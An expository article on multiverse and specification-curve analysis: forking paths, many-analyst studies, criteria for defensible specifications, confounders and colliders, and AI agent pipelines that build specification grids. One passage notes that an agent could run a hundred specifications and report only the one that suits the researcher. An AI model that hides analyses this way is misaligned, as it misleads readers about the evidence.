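# Automated multiverse and specification-curve analysis: reporting every defensible result instead of one

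## One dataset, many defensible analyses

In a multiverse analysis, an analyst runs every defensible version of an analysis on the same data and reports all the results instead of choosing one. Specification-curve analysis, a closely related method, plots all the results in order of size and marks under each one the decisions that produced it. Both methods address the decisions analysts make between the raw file and the published number, such as which participants to leave out, how to turn questionnaire answers into a score, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Readers rarely see these decisions, but people who work with data know that several of them could usually have gone another way without a reviewer objecting.

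Some vocabulary makes this easier to discuss. A *choice* is a point in the analysis where more than one course is possible, such as how to treat outliers, and an *option* is one of the courses open there. Pick one option at every choice and you have a *specification*: one complete way of analysing the data, from the sample and variables to the model and the standard errors (the measure of how uncertain the answer is). Each specification yields one *estimate*, a number for the size of the effect. Specifications multiply quickly. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, imagine a study with three ways to measure the explanatory variable, two ways to process the data, three models and two ways of fitting them, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 specifications. Not all 36 need survive, because options that are fine separately can clash. An aggressive rule for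 removing outliers, for instance, may leave a small sample too thin for a complicated model. (Roughly, a specification is *defensible* if it tests the stated claim, is statistically valid and does not merely repeat another one in the set.)

The *estimand* is the exact quantity in the world that an analysis is meant to estimate. The question "Does immigration weaken support for the welfare state?" is too broad to be an estimand. "How much does support for public pensions change when the foreign-born share of a country's population rises by one percentage point?" comes much closer. Two specifications with different estimands can give different numbers without contradicting each other.

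A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p falls below 0.05. If there is no effect, a researcher who chooses one test in advance still has a 5% chance of getting a significant result, called a *false positive*. That rate applies to the whole procedure, including what the researcher would have done with different data. Someone who runs twenty independent tests and reports the best has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of finding a significant result when there is no effect. Twenty specifications run on the same data are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

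### One test can still mislead

*P-hacking* is running many analyses and keeping the one that reaches significance. Most researchers can truthfully say they have never done this, but Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that their results can still have the same problem.

"The Garden of Forking Paths" (Gelman and Loken, 2013) writes a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the analysis choices, such as exclusions, codings, control variables and which comparison to look at. If a researcher fixes φ before seeing the data and computes one test, the p-value has its intended meaning. A p-hacker computes T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, then reports the best result. A third researcher makes a series of sensible decisions after looking at the data and computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)). Different data would have led to different but equally sensible decisions,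 which is a problem because the p-value assumes that the same test would be used on every dataset that might have turned up.

"The Garden of Forking Paths" gives the hypothetical example of a study testing whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths problem depending on whether it concerns health care or the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, that fits the theory, since men are supposedly more ideological. If it appears only among women, that also fits, because women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide where to cut a seven-point scale of party identification and how to treat independents. They run one of the many possible analyses without feeling that they chose it.

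Gelman and Loken argue that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. This is their answer to the usual defence that the hypothesis came first, which they accept is often true. Their example is a pair of 2013 papers in the same psychology journal on how the menstrual cycle affects behaviour. One compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days and reported an effect across women in general. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, excluded the rest, and reported opposite effects for single women and for women in relationships. Each found a significant result in the comparison it chose. The example shows that the researchers had a choice of comparisons, but not that either team would have chosen differently had its data come out differently. Gelman and Loken concede that criticising people for analyses they never ran may look unfair, but they argue that p-values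 leave no alternative, since a p-value is itself a statement about data nobody collected. They add that the number of possible analyses would matter much less with large effects, big samples and precise measurement.

### The fertility multiverse

The second of those papers, by Kristina Durante and two colleagues, became the standard worked example. In 2016 Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel ran the analyses that Durante's team could have run on the same data.

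Durante's team surveyed 275 women in Study 1 and 502 in Study 2. They reported that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious when fertile. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another. Its p-value was 0.012 in Study 1 and 0.004 in Study 2. Steegen and colleagues kept the original statistical tests and varied only the five choices they found in how the raw answers were turned into a dataset.

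| Choice | Options | Number in Study 1 | Number in Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cycle days count as high and low fertility | Five sets of day ranges | 5 | 5 |
| How to predict the start of the next period | From computed cycle length, from reported cycle length, or (Study 2 only) from the woman's own expected date | 2 | 3 |
| Who counts as single | Three ways of treating women who are "dating or involved with only one partner" | 3 | 3 |
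| Whether to drop women with irregular cycles | Keep all, drop by computed length, drop by reported length | 3 | 3 |
| Whether to drop women unsure of their dates | Keep or drop | 2 | 2 |
| All combinations | | 180 | 270 |
| Combinations left after removing inconsistent ones | | 120 | 210 |

The inconsistent combinations predict a woman's next period from her computed cycle length but exclude women by their reported cycle length, or the reverse. Each mismatch accounts for 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, so the team removed 60 from each study. Where possible, the team took its options from papers by Durante and her collaborators, who had used all five sets of fertile days at some point, so it is hard to dismiss the alternatives as a critic's inventions.

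In Study 1, 7 of the 120 specifications (just under 6%) gave a significant interaction, including the published one. That is close to the 5% expected on average from noise, but the comparison is only suggestive because the specifications share nearly all their data, so their results are correlated. Study 2 supported the claim more strongly, with 88 of 210 specifications (42%) significant. For the other outcomes in Study 2, the share ranged from 8% for attitudes on fiscal policy to 57% for which presidential candidate a woman would donate to.

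For religiosity in Study 2, the result depended mainly on how women who were dating one partner were classified and which days counted as fertile. When these women were counted as being in a relationship, most specifications lost significance. When they were counted as single, as in the original paper, or left out, the result held consistently with the original day ranges and with a slightly wider version of them, but disappeared when days 9–17 were compared with the rest of the cycle. The exclusion rules hardly mattered. For attitudes on social issues, the result depended almost entirely on how the dating women were classified. For voting and donations, there was no clear pattern, and every choice seemed able to change the result.

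A reader with a good reason to prefer one definition of fertile days can look at only the results that use it. Steegen and colleagues think readers without such a reason should reserve judgment, since a large p-value mostly indicates uncertainty and doesn't prove that fertility has no effect. Some specifications also use fewer women, which by itself tends to raise p-values. Steegen and colleagues blame weak theory and loose measurement. A survey question that separated casual dating from a committed relationship would have removed one choice and cut the two sets to 40 and 70.

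*Preregistration*, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data, deals with forking paths because φ can no longer depend on y. Steegen and colleagues hold that it leaves the other half of the problem unsolved, since a specification chosen in advance can be just as arbitrary. If Durante's team had registered exactly the specification it published, the p-value of 0.012 would have been valid, but 113 of the 120 specifications would still have conflicted with it and gone unreported. Preregistration combines well with multiverse analysis, and Short and colleagues recommend registering the whole multiverse in advance.

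### When different people analyse the same data

In many-analyst studies, many teams analyze the same dataset to answer the same question, each using the methods it thinks best. These studies test whether working scientists would choose different analyses or whether the alternatives are only ones a critic would invent.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The results were expressed as odds ratios, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.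 Neither their expertise, their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of their methods readily explained the spread in results.

The often-quoted range of estimates makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The estimate of 2.93 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so that team's analysis could rule out very little. Twenty of the 29 estimates lie between 1.18 and 1.48. The teams' conclusions did differ in a way that matters, because a newspaper reporting on one team picked at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of writing that the data showed no significant bias. Silberzahn and colleagues distinguish this good-faith variation from both p-hacking and forking paths, and note that preregistration would not have prevented it.

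A larger study produced a more alarming headline. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. All participants became co-authors whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result. Of the 1,253 estimates that came back, a quarter were significantly negative, 16.9% were significantly positive, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. The teams' own verdicts split too: 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 said the data could not test it. (Some teams gave two verdicts, one for each measure of immigration.)

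The organisers then tried to explain the spread. They catalogued 166 decisions, kept the 107 that at least three teams had taken, and used them to predict the estimates. About 95% of the variance stayed unexplained. The same code on the same data gives the same answer, so the decisions must determine the estimates, but the organisers could not find a simple rule linking the two. The unexplained variance is therefore not proof that results are mostly random. Even in a multiverse of 2,304 models that the organisers generated themselves, 23 known decisions explained only about 16% of the variance. Presumably much of the rest comes from how decisions combine, as in the example of relationship status and fertile days.

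Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because the data held two measures of immigration and six of policy support, on matters as different as pensions and housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in which social scientists have a given hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. Engzell's point applies to any multiverse, because mixing estimands muddles the result. But it seems weaker as an explanation of the spread in this study, since the organisers' models accounted for which measures each team had used and still explained very little.

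Researchers dispute whether the analysts' politics affected their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied the same teams and reported that those favouring immigration had obtained more positive estimates than those opposing it, because they had picked different specifications. The raw gap in averages was small and grew only after adjustment, chiefly for the teams' academic disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, replied that the finding depended on a coding error that had dropped 80 data points from four teams, and that it lost significance once they corrected the error. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau deny that there was an error. Because the finding itself depends on the specification,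 it would be unwise to rely on it as evidence for or against ideological bias.

Each of these is a single case, and the organisers may have picked questions that were bound to divide people. To avoid this problem, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) sampled 100 published studies and had at least five analysts reanalyse one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes matched much less often, with about a third of the comparable estimates falling within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the published conclusion. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data. These results show less disagreement than the immigration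 study and are probably more typical, although the sample excluded studies whose data were unobtainable or whose results the organisers could not reproduce.

### Where the method came from

Economists were the first to examine how much results depend on the analyst's choices. In 1983 Edward Leamer complained of the "whimsical" choices behind published regressions, and he later argued for showing how far an estimate moves as the assumptions change. In 1997 Xavier Sala-i-Martin ran some two million regressions on economic growth and looked at the whole distribution of estimates for each variable. In medicine, John Ioannidis named the same phenomenon the "vibration of effects" in 2008, and in 2015 he, Chirag Patel and Belinda Burford measured how much results shift with the choice of control variables. Psychologists took up the problem because of their field's replication crisis. Uri Simonsohn,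 Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson circulated the specification curve in 2015 and published it in 2020, with more emphasis on testing all the results jointly. Between those dates, Steegen and colleagues introduced the term "multiverse". Other fields have their own names for much the same thing, and Short and colleagues propose "multiverse analysis" as the common name.

For most of this history, the obstacle to running many analyses was labour. The red-card project needed 61 analysts and a timeline of twenty months. Its organisers recommend a multiverse or a specification curve to researchers who lack the resources to recruit many analysts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. Even then, someone has to code every option and check that the combinations make sense. An AI *agent*, meaning a language model that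 reads files, writes and runs code, and acts on the results, can now do that work with little human effort. It can also make p-hacking easier. The tedium of trying a hundred specifications by hand used to limit p-hacking somewhat, but an agent can run all hundred and return only the one that suits the researcher, with a plausible reason for every choice in it. A reader who sees only that result cannot tell how many others were tried first.

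## What makes a specification defensible

An agent can run a thousand specifications overnight, but someone has to choose them, and that choice can determine the result. Leaving out specifications that don't support a weak finding makes it look solid, while adding many poor ones can hide a real effect.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, give three conditions for including a specification. It must be consistent with the theory, the analyst must expect it to be statistically valid, and it must not be redundant with another specification. The analyst excludes every combination of options that fails a condition. The method is meant to remove the influence of arbitrary decisions and keep that of reasoned ones, so it depends heavily on the analyst's ability to tell them apart.

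### Hard cases for the three conditions

Suppose the theory is that sleep improves memory, and participants say whether they have seen each word on a screen before. One analyst scores the share of correct answers. Another uses d′ ("d-prime"), which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is how often someone says yes to old words, the false-alarm rate is how often they say yes to new ones, and z converts a proportion into standard-deviation units. This corrects for a general readiness to say yes. If half the words are old, a person who says yes to 90% of old words and 40% of new ones gets 75% right, as does a person who says yes to 75% and 25%, but their d′ scores are 1.53 and 1.35. Short and colleagues note that both measures are common and easy to defend singly, but capture different things. Whether both are consistent with the theory depends on what it means by memory.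 If the theory doesn't define memory, the first condition cannot exclude either measure, so vague theories allow larger sets of specifications.

Statistical validity is also a matter of judgment. In 2014 Kiju Jung and three colleagues reported that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, which they attributed to people taking those hurricanes less seriously. Deaths are counts, so the team used negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary more than Poisson regression allows. The 2020 version of *Specification curve analysis*, by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, also includes ordinary linear regression on log(deaths + 1), although some statisticians advise against it because it did worse than the count models in simulations. Those simulations drew their data from the same count models, but the reason to run the linear regression is doubt that real hurricane deaths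 follow such a model.

That seems right to me as a reading of "expected to be valid", but the condition still has work to do.

In a simulation by Simonsohn and colleagues, Poisson regression produced false positives more than 40% of the time, instead of 5%, when the counts violated its assumptions. Including such a specification mostly adds false positives to the set.

Redundant specifications should be dropped, but it isn't always clear which ones are redundant. The 2015 paper's example is log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1), which are so alike that an analyst should keep only one. If x is a number of deaths, the step from 0 to 1 is 0.69 with log(x + 1) and 4.6 with log(x + 0.01), while the step from 100 to 1,000 is about 2.3 with both. With the smaller constant, then, going from 0 deaths to 1 counts as a bigger change than going from 100 to 1,000. That makes it a different analysis, but no rule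 sets where between 1 and 0.01 the difference becomes large enough to keep both versions. The choice matters because near-copies add weight to one idea. If the set has ten versions of one idea and two of another, any percentage computed over it will mostly reflect the first, whether or not the analyst intended that.

In *Theory and methods of the multiverse*, Cantone and Tomaselli (2023) complain that researchers still define "reasonableness" mostly subjectively. Simonsohn and his co-authors would partly agree, since they hold that only an expert, not an algorithm, can pick the set of specifications, and that different experts will pick different sets.

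### Options that only look interchangeable

An option can be reasonable and still answer the question less well than another. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that analysts should put options in the same set only if there are grounds to consider those options equivalent. They discuss three ways options can fail this test: the options may measure the concept with different accuracy, target different effects, or estimate the same effect with different precision.

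Accuracy of measurement is the easiest criterion to quantify. Suppose four questions each correlate 0.60 with the trait they are meant to measure, and their errors are unrelated. Their sum correlates 0.83 with the trait. If the trait's true correlation with some outcome is 0.30, a single question will correlate about 0.18 with that outcome, and the sum about 0.25. In a sample of 100 people, 0.25 is statistically significant but 0.18 is not. A multiverse that includes both measures will therefore make the result seem fragile, even though the difference was predictable beforehand.

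In their 2019 study of teenagers' well-being and digital technology, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used every combination of items from some questionnaires as a separate measure of well-being. One questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in scores reflected real differences rather than measurement error. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single item from it would have a reliability of about 0.14, and a combination of four about 0.39. Orben and Przybylski included more than 15,000 such shortened measures in their set of specifications.

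Precision can differ just as much. In one study of social class and generosity, the sample ranged from 114 to 300 participants depending on the exclusion rules. Other things being equal, the smaller sample gives a margin of error about 60% wider.

Del Giudice and Gangestad sort choices into three types according to what the analyst knows about the options.

| Type | What the analyst has reason to believe | What to do | Example |
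|---|---|---|---|
| E (equivalent) | The options measure equally well, target the same effect and have similar precision | Put them all in one set | Several outlier cutoffs that remove nearly the same few people |
| N (not equivalent) | One option is better, or the options target different effects | Keep the better option, and analyse any other effect of interest separately | A single item against the full questionnaire |
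| U (uncertain) | The options may differ, but nobody knows which is better | Run them separately and treat the comparison as exploratory | A questionnaire against a behavioural observation of the same trait |

An analyst who has no favourite among several options may be unsure which is right, which is different from judging them equivalent. Equivalent options should give the same answer apart from noise, whereas uncertain ones may give different answers because one of them is wrong. Averaging those answers hides the disagreement, which is what the analyst most needs to know about.

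Mixing the types quickly fills the set with worse specifications because options multiply. Five choices with two options each make 32 specifications. If each choice has one clearly better option, only one of the 32 (3%) uses the better option every time. With three options per choice, it is one in 243 (0.4%). The median of such a set mostly describes analyses that nobody should have preferred, but the set's size makes it look thorough.

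Short and colleagues report that some researchers doubt equivalence exists at all, because any difference in processing changes the data somehow, while others would rather grade equivalence on a continuous scale. Del Giudice and Gangestad need only the weaker idea that the difference is too small to matter for the conclusion. Someone must still decide which differences are that small.

The purpose of the analysis matters too. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe the fertility multiverse as a critique of one team's study. Mixing options that are not equivalent is fine for that purpose, because the question is what the team might plausibly have reported, but not when the same set is used to estimate the effect of fertility on religiosity.

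### Why control variables are rarely an arbitrary choice

A *control variable* is one that the analyst holds constant statistically to compare people who are alike in that respect. Many multiverse analyses routinely include results "with and without controls". Whether that makes sense depends on how the control is causally related to the other variables.

Del Giudice and Gangestad imagine a study of whether inflammation causes depression. Age affects both, which makes it a *confounder*. Inflammation causes pain and pain causes depression, so pain is a *mediator*, a step on the path from cause to effect. Fatigue is a *collider*, because inflammation and depression both cause it.

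Here is a simpler version with invented numbers. Suppose these equations are exactly true:

- inflammation = 0.5 × age + noise
- pain = 0.5 × inflammation + noise
- depression = 0.2 × inflammation + 0.4 × pain + 0.5 × age + noise
- fatigue = 0.6 × inflammation + depression + noise

Age and the noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 1. One more unit of inflammation raises depression by 0.2 directly and by another 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through pain, for a total effect of 0.4. With unlimited data, and therefore no sampling error, a regression of depression on inflammation gives the following results.

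| Variables held constant | Coefficient on inflammation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | The total effect plus 0.20 of bias from age |
| Age | 0.40 | The total effect |
| Age and pain | 0.20 | The direct effect |
| Age, pain and fatigue | −0.20 | Neither effect, and the sign is wrong |

Without controls, the estimated effect of inflammation includes part of the effect of age. The variance of inflammation is 0.5² + 1 = 1.25, so each extra unit of inflammation is associated with 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 more units of age, and each unit of age adds 0.5 to depression. The bias is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and controlling for age removes it. Controlling for pain as well changes the estimand from the total effect to the direct effect but removes no further bias. An analyst could reasonably want to estimate either effect.

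Strangely, controlling for fatigue makes the coefficient on inflammation negative. Among equally tired people, those with a lot of inflammation are less likely to be depressed, because inflammation already explains their tiredness. With age and pain held constant, the regression combines two estimates of a person's depression. The estimate from inflammation is 0.2 × inflammation, and the estimate from tiredness is fatigue − 0.6 × inflammation. They are equally noisy in this example, so the best prediction averages them, and the coefficient on inflammation becomes (0.2 − 0.6)/2 = −0.20.

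If an analyst treats all three controls as optional and runs all eight combinations, four estimates are positive and four are negative, with a median of about 0.05. Both real effects are positive and the example contains no uncertainty, but a reader who saw these estimates would probably conclude that the evidence is too fragile to trust.

Del Giudice and Gangestad's own demonstration adds sampling error and imperfect measurement. They simulated data for 300 people with a direct effect of 0.20 and measured inflammation with four biomarkers, one of which was poor. A mechanical multiverse combined 19 ways of using the biomarkers, 16 sets of controls and four treatments of outliers, for 1,216 specifications. The estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01, and only 27% were significant.

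They then sorted the choices by type. They always controlled for age, because it is a confounder, and for pain, because they wanted the direct effect. They left out a genetic variable that could only reduce precision. They combined two biomarker scores (the sum of all four or of the best three) with three outlier cutoffs, which made six specifications. They imagined researchers who did not know whether fatigue was a collider or a mediator, so they ran the six specifications both without fatigue and with it. Without fatigue, which was correct in this simulation, all six estimates were significant and between 0.14 and 0.16. They fell short of 0.20 mainly because the biomarkers are imperfect. With fatigue, the estimates were between −0.04 and 0.01.

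The data cannot show which set is right, because both causal stories predict the same relationships among the variables, so a researcher would need an experiment or a better theory to decide. Still, reporting "about 0.15 if fatigue is a collider, about zero if it is a mediator" is far more useful than reporting a median of 0.01. The simulation shows how badly a mixed set can mislead, but not how often published ones do.

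The 2018 draft of the specification-curve paper, which Del Giudice and Gangestad quote, describes results with and without a set of controls as "different answers to different questions". By contrast, Patel, Burford and Ioannidis's 2015 work on the vibration of effects estimated predictors of death under every combination of 13 controls, including diabetes, heart disease and physical activity. Each of these could be a confounder or a mediator, depending on the predictor, so estimates could be expected to vary widely. Short and colleagues take a middle position. They say that varying the controls can be useful for comparing models, but that anyone testing the robustness of one effect should consider a separate multiverse for each set of controls. Some decisions about controls do look arbitrary, such as whether to enter age in years or in five-year bands, but whether to control for age at all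 usually isn't an arbitrary choice.

### The dispute over hurricane names

The hurricane study is a real example of these problems. Within months of publishing it, the journal printed four critical letters, each proposing a different analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues picked the study for this reason and identified five families of analytic choices.

| Choice | Jung's team | Alternatives in the set |
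|---|---|---|
| Which storms to leave out | The two deadliest, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416) | None, Katrina alone, or the two deadliest plus up to three of the costliest remaining storms |
| How to measure femininity | Ratings on a scale from 1 to 11 | Whether the name is male or female |
| Which model to fit | Negative binomial regression | Linear regression on log(deaths + 1) |
| What the theory predicts | Feminine names matter more when a storm does more damage | They matter more in storms with stronger winds or a higher category, or they raise deaths across the board |
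| What to control for | No control for year in the main analysis | The storm's year, or whether it came after 1979, each interacting with damage |

They also varied whether damage entered the model in dollars or as a logarithm. They ran 1,728 specifications and expressed each result as the number of extra deaths from a feminine name. The estimates ranged from −1 to +12. Nearly all were positive, as Jung's team had predicted, but only 37 (about 2%) were significant. The few negative estimates came only from unusual combinations of options, such as linear regression with the logarithm of damage and no control for year. A joint test of all the specifications also found no evidence of an effect.

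The critics disagreed with Jung's team, and with each other, about which analyses were valid. In one letter, Björn and Sören Christensen objected that the analysis included outlying storms with more than 100 deaths, and Steve Maley made the same objection in another. Daniel Malter argued that the model needed an interaction between a storm's intensity and its damage, while Laura Bakkensen and William Larson argued that damage should not be in the model at all. A reader who wanted to know whether names matter would apparently have had to resolve these disagreements first.

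The specification curve makes that unnecessary, because even with the original storms and the original treatment of damage, the result loses significance after almost any other arbitrary change. Simonsohn and colleagues remark that the journal could have published nearly 1,700 letters with specifications that made the effect go away, and 37 replies with specifications that brought it back.

By Del Giudice and Gangestad's standards, though, the set includes specifications that are not equivalent. Atlantic hurricanes have alternated between men's and women's names only since 1979, so the gender of a name is correlated with the storm's date. If older storms were deadlier for other reasons, year is a confounder, and specifications that omit it are worse. The set also mixes an effect across all storms with an effect that grows with damage. These are different estimands, even when both are expressed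 in deaths. Splitting the set would be reasonable, but it probably wouldn't rescue the original finding, which already fails under small changes that don't alter the research question.

The set also leaves out some defensible specifications. For example, it excludes tropical storms that never reach hurricane strength, although they also have names and kill people. Including them would more than double the sample. Simonsohn and colleagues call this a sensible check, but left it out because adding data is not so easy for most papers. They concede that nobody can think of every valid specification in one sitting.

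### If experts disagree about the set

Rohrer and colleagues doubt that sorting options by type will settle much in practice. The sorting depends on how well researchers know their subject and their statistics. Social scientists are often unsure of the causal model, so many choices will be Type U, and each one adds a separate multiverse for the reader to digest. Without preregistration, a researcher could also decide which options are equivalent by checking which ones support the preferred result. They warn that even if everyone is honest, "every researcher may end up with their own multiverse".

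They give the example of screen time. From three datasets, Orben and Przybylski concluded that digital technology has at most a small association with teenagers' well-being. Jean Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their analytic choices, ran their own specification curve on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. The teams continued to disagree even though both had reported many results instead of one.

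Experts who disagree about how to handle outliers can find it easier to agree on a set of specifications than on a single analysis, because each only has to accept the other's cutoff as reasonable, not as the best. Allowing a set helps much less when they disagree about causes, because someone who thinks fatigue is a collider cannot accept any specification that controls for it.

Simonsohn and colleagues argue that comparing researchers' sets of specifications shows what they disagree about, though they do not claim that their method ends such debates. Two researchers may accept almost the same specifications and merely have reported different ones, in which case publishing both sets shows that they had little to disagree about. Or they may accept different specifications because they hold different theories or trust different statistical methods. More analysis of the same data won't resolve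 that disagreement, but the researchers will at least know its source.

The comparison does help in the screen-time case, because one conclusion concerns digital technology and adolescents in general, while the other concerns social media and girls. These are different estimands, so both conclusions could be true. Something similar happened in political science, where Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas reported that results varied widely across a very large number of models. Katrin Auspurg answered that many of the models were unjustified once one chose a clear estimand, and that those models had produced much of the variation. According to Rohrer and colleagues, Auspurg and Brüderl found in 2021 that the spread of results in the red-card project shrank greatly when they kept only analyses that plausibly had the same target.

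However, this reply makes more work for critics. A critic can find the flaws in one regression in an afternoon, but hundreds of specifications may each have their own flaw. Comparing two sets of specifications is realistic only if both teams publish their options with a reason for each, so that a critic can reject an option once instead of objecting to every specification that uses it.

### Asking independent raters

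Letting outsiders propose and judge the options can reduce the influence of any single team. In *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (2025), Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues tried this on a question about language. People recognise "dog" faster after "cat" than after "car", and the team wanted to know whether the word pairs that show this effect most strongly in English also do so in German.

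The team collected options from 34 papers and from a survey of researchers with relevant experience. It received 67 survey responses and discarded three because the respondents had relied on generative AI. This produced 18 choices with two to 25 options each, which combine into about 1.7 billion specifications. The team then asked the same researchers to rate each option as "appropriate", "inappropriate" or "don't know", and to rank the appropriate ones. Fifty-six completed this second survey. An analyst can use such ratings to build a set from each rater's favourite specification, or to combine all the options that more than half of the raters approve.

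This makes it harder for a team to leave out an inconvenient option that other experts consider normal. It still requires judgment, since someone chooses the raters and the 50% threshold, and a team with too many specifications could raise the threshold to 60%. The raters in this study were drawn from the people who had proposed the options.

More importantly, the raters judged whether each option was appropriate, not whether the options were equivalent. A panel could approve both the share of correct answers and d′, and the set would still mix two measures of memory. Heyman and colleagues advise making the specifications as equivalent as possible when the aim is to test robustness. They kept the final statistical test fixed and varied only how to prepare the data, which avoids the problem with controls but doesn't guarantee equal precision. Using AI agents as raters would leave the same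 gap unless the agents were explicitly told to judge equivalence.

When raters cannot decide whether specifications are equivalent, analysts can sometimes use data to do so. Short and colleagues describe choosing a criterion, such as reliability, and treating specifications as equivalent if they score within a stated margin of each other. The criterion should not be the size of the effect under study, because keeping only specifications with similar effects guarantees that the results will agree. Del Giudice and Gangestad avoided this problem when they examined their weak biomarker by checking its correlations with the other biomarkers and the genetic variable, without looking at its correlation with depression.

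## How agents list and run the specifications

Once analysts have agreed on a set of defensible specifications, older software can automate the most repetitive part of coding and running them. Agents can now do nearly all of the work, including proposing and judging the options.

### Tools that a person had to fill in

*Boba* (2020), by Liu, Kale and colleagues, presents a program of the same name that spares analysts from writing nearly the same script hundreds of times. The analyst writes one script and marks the places where it could differ. A mark can hold a list of values, such as an outlier cutoff of 10 or 200, or alternative blocks of code, such as two statistical models. Boba then writes a separate script for every combination. The analyst can also specify that some options are incompatible, or that a choice arises only after a particular option. For example, if there are two cutoffs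 and two models, and only one model needs a further setting with two possible values, Boba writes 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 scripts.

The original code for the fertility multiverse repeated the analysis inside five nested loops, and an error partway through would have stopped the program before it saved anything. The Boba version of Study 1 produces 120 separate scripts, so one can fail without affecting the others. *multiverse* (2023), by Sarma, Kale and colleagues, describes a package that does much the same in notebooks written in R, a programming language for statistics.

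With both tools, the analyst must think of the choices, decide which options are reasonable and write the code for each. Liu and colleagues also found that mechanically combining options that each looked reasonable could produce models that fitted the data badly. When they rebuilt the hurricane multiverse, almost all the largest estimates came from such models. Some of these models never predicted fewer than three deaths, although many of the storms killed fewer than that.

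Gu, Jun and Althoff point out in *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2023) that a bug may affect only a few of the hundreds or thousands of scripts in a multiverse. Their debugging tool first runs a much smaller set of combinations and groups the error messages. The 13 analysts who tried it struggled to understand which combinations the multiverse contained, let alone fix the bugs. Error messages also reveal only code that crashes, and a script with the wrong control variables will usually run without crashing.

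### A fixed grid built by agents

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, used agents for almost all of this work. They took 324 finance and accounting papers that rely on 13 natural experiments (events outside the researchers' control, such as a new state law, that affect only some firms). For each paper, the agents built a *grid*, the set of specifications formed by combining options from a fixed list. The work is split into 18 roles. No agent checks its own work, and scripts check the files between steps.

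The agents first try to reproduce the paper's main estimate. One agent looks for the authors' data and code, but it found data or code for only 20 papers, and data for only eight of those. For the rest, another agent follows the paper's description to rebuild the dataset from the original databases or from substitutes. If the new estimate differs from the published one by more than 10%, and by more than rounding could explain, an auditor searches the data and code for errors. The estimates differed by this much for 271 of the 324 papers. The auditor found more than minor errors in 24 of them, and 14 of those then passed. For many of the others, the pipeline built the grid around an estimate that did not closely match the published one. A claim can therefore do badly in its grid partly because the agents' data differ from the authors'.

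Another agent then lists every choice that could affect the estimate and the options a careful analyst might take for each, without judging them. The median paper had 26 choices and 215 options. A separate agent, the choice auditor, rates each option against a rubric based on the three conditions of Simonsohn and colleagues.

| Rating | Share of 69,189 options | What happens to the option |
|---|---|---|
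| Valid | 52% | It can enter the grid |
| Questionable | 27% | It can enter the grid, with a flag |
| Invalid | 21% | The grid may not include it among the options it varies |

The rubric's examples of invalid options include controlling for a variable that the treatment affects, which is the problem with controlling for pain in the inflammation example. The auditor judges the paper's own options by the same standard. In 259 papers, it left out at least one of the paper's options, either by rating it invalid or by fixing that choice at a different option. To show how much leaving these options out matters, another agent runs a companion grid with the authors' options restored.

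Next, the auditor picks the four to eight choices it thinks matter most and combines their valid and questionable options in every possible way. It fixes every other choice at a single option, usually the paper's own. The resulting grid must contain 100 to 250 specifications. The median grid varies six choices and has 192 specifications. For example, four choices with two options each, one with three and one with four would give that number.

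About a third of the options that survived the rating were questionable, but only 8% of the options in the grids were. The auditor apparently preferred choices it had few doubts about, or dropped doubtful options to stay under the limit. Even so, 38% of the specifications contain at least one questionable option, because each specification combines about six options. In 40 grids, the auditor also fixed a choice at an option it had rated invalid, usually the paper's own, so every specification in those grids includes that option.

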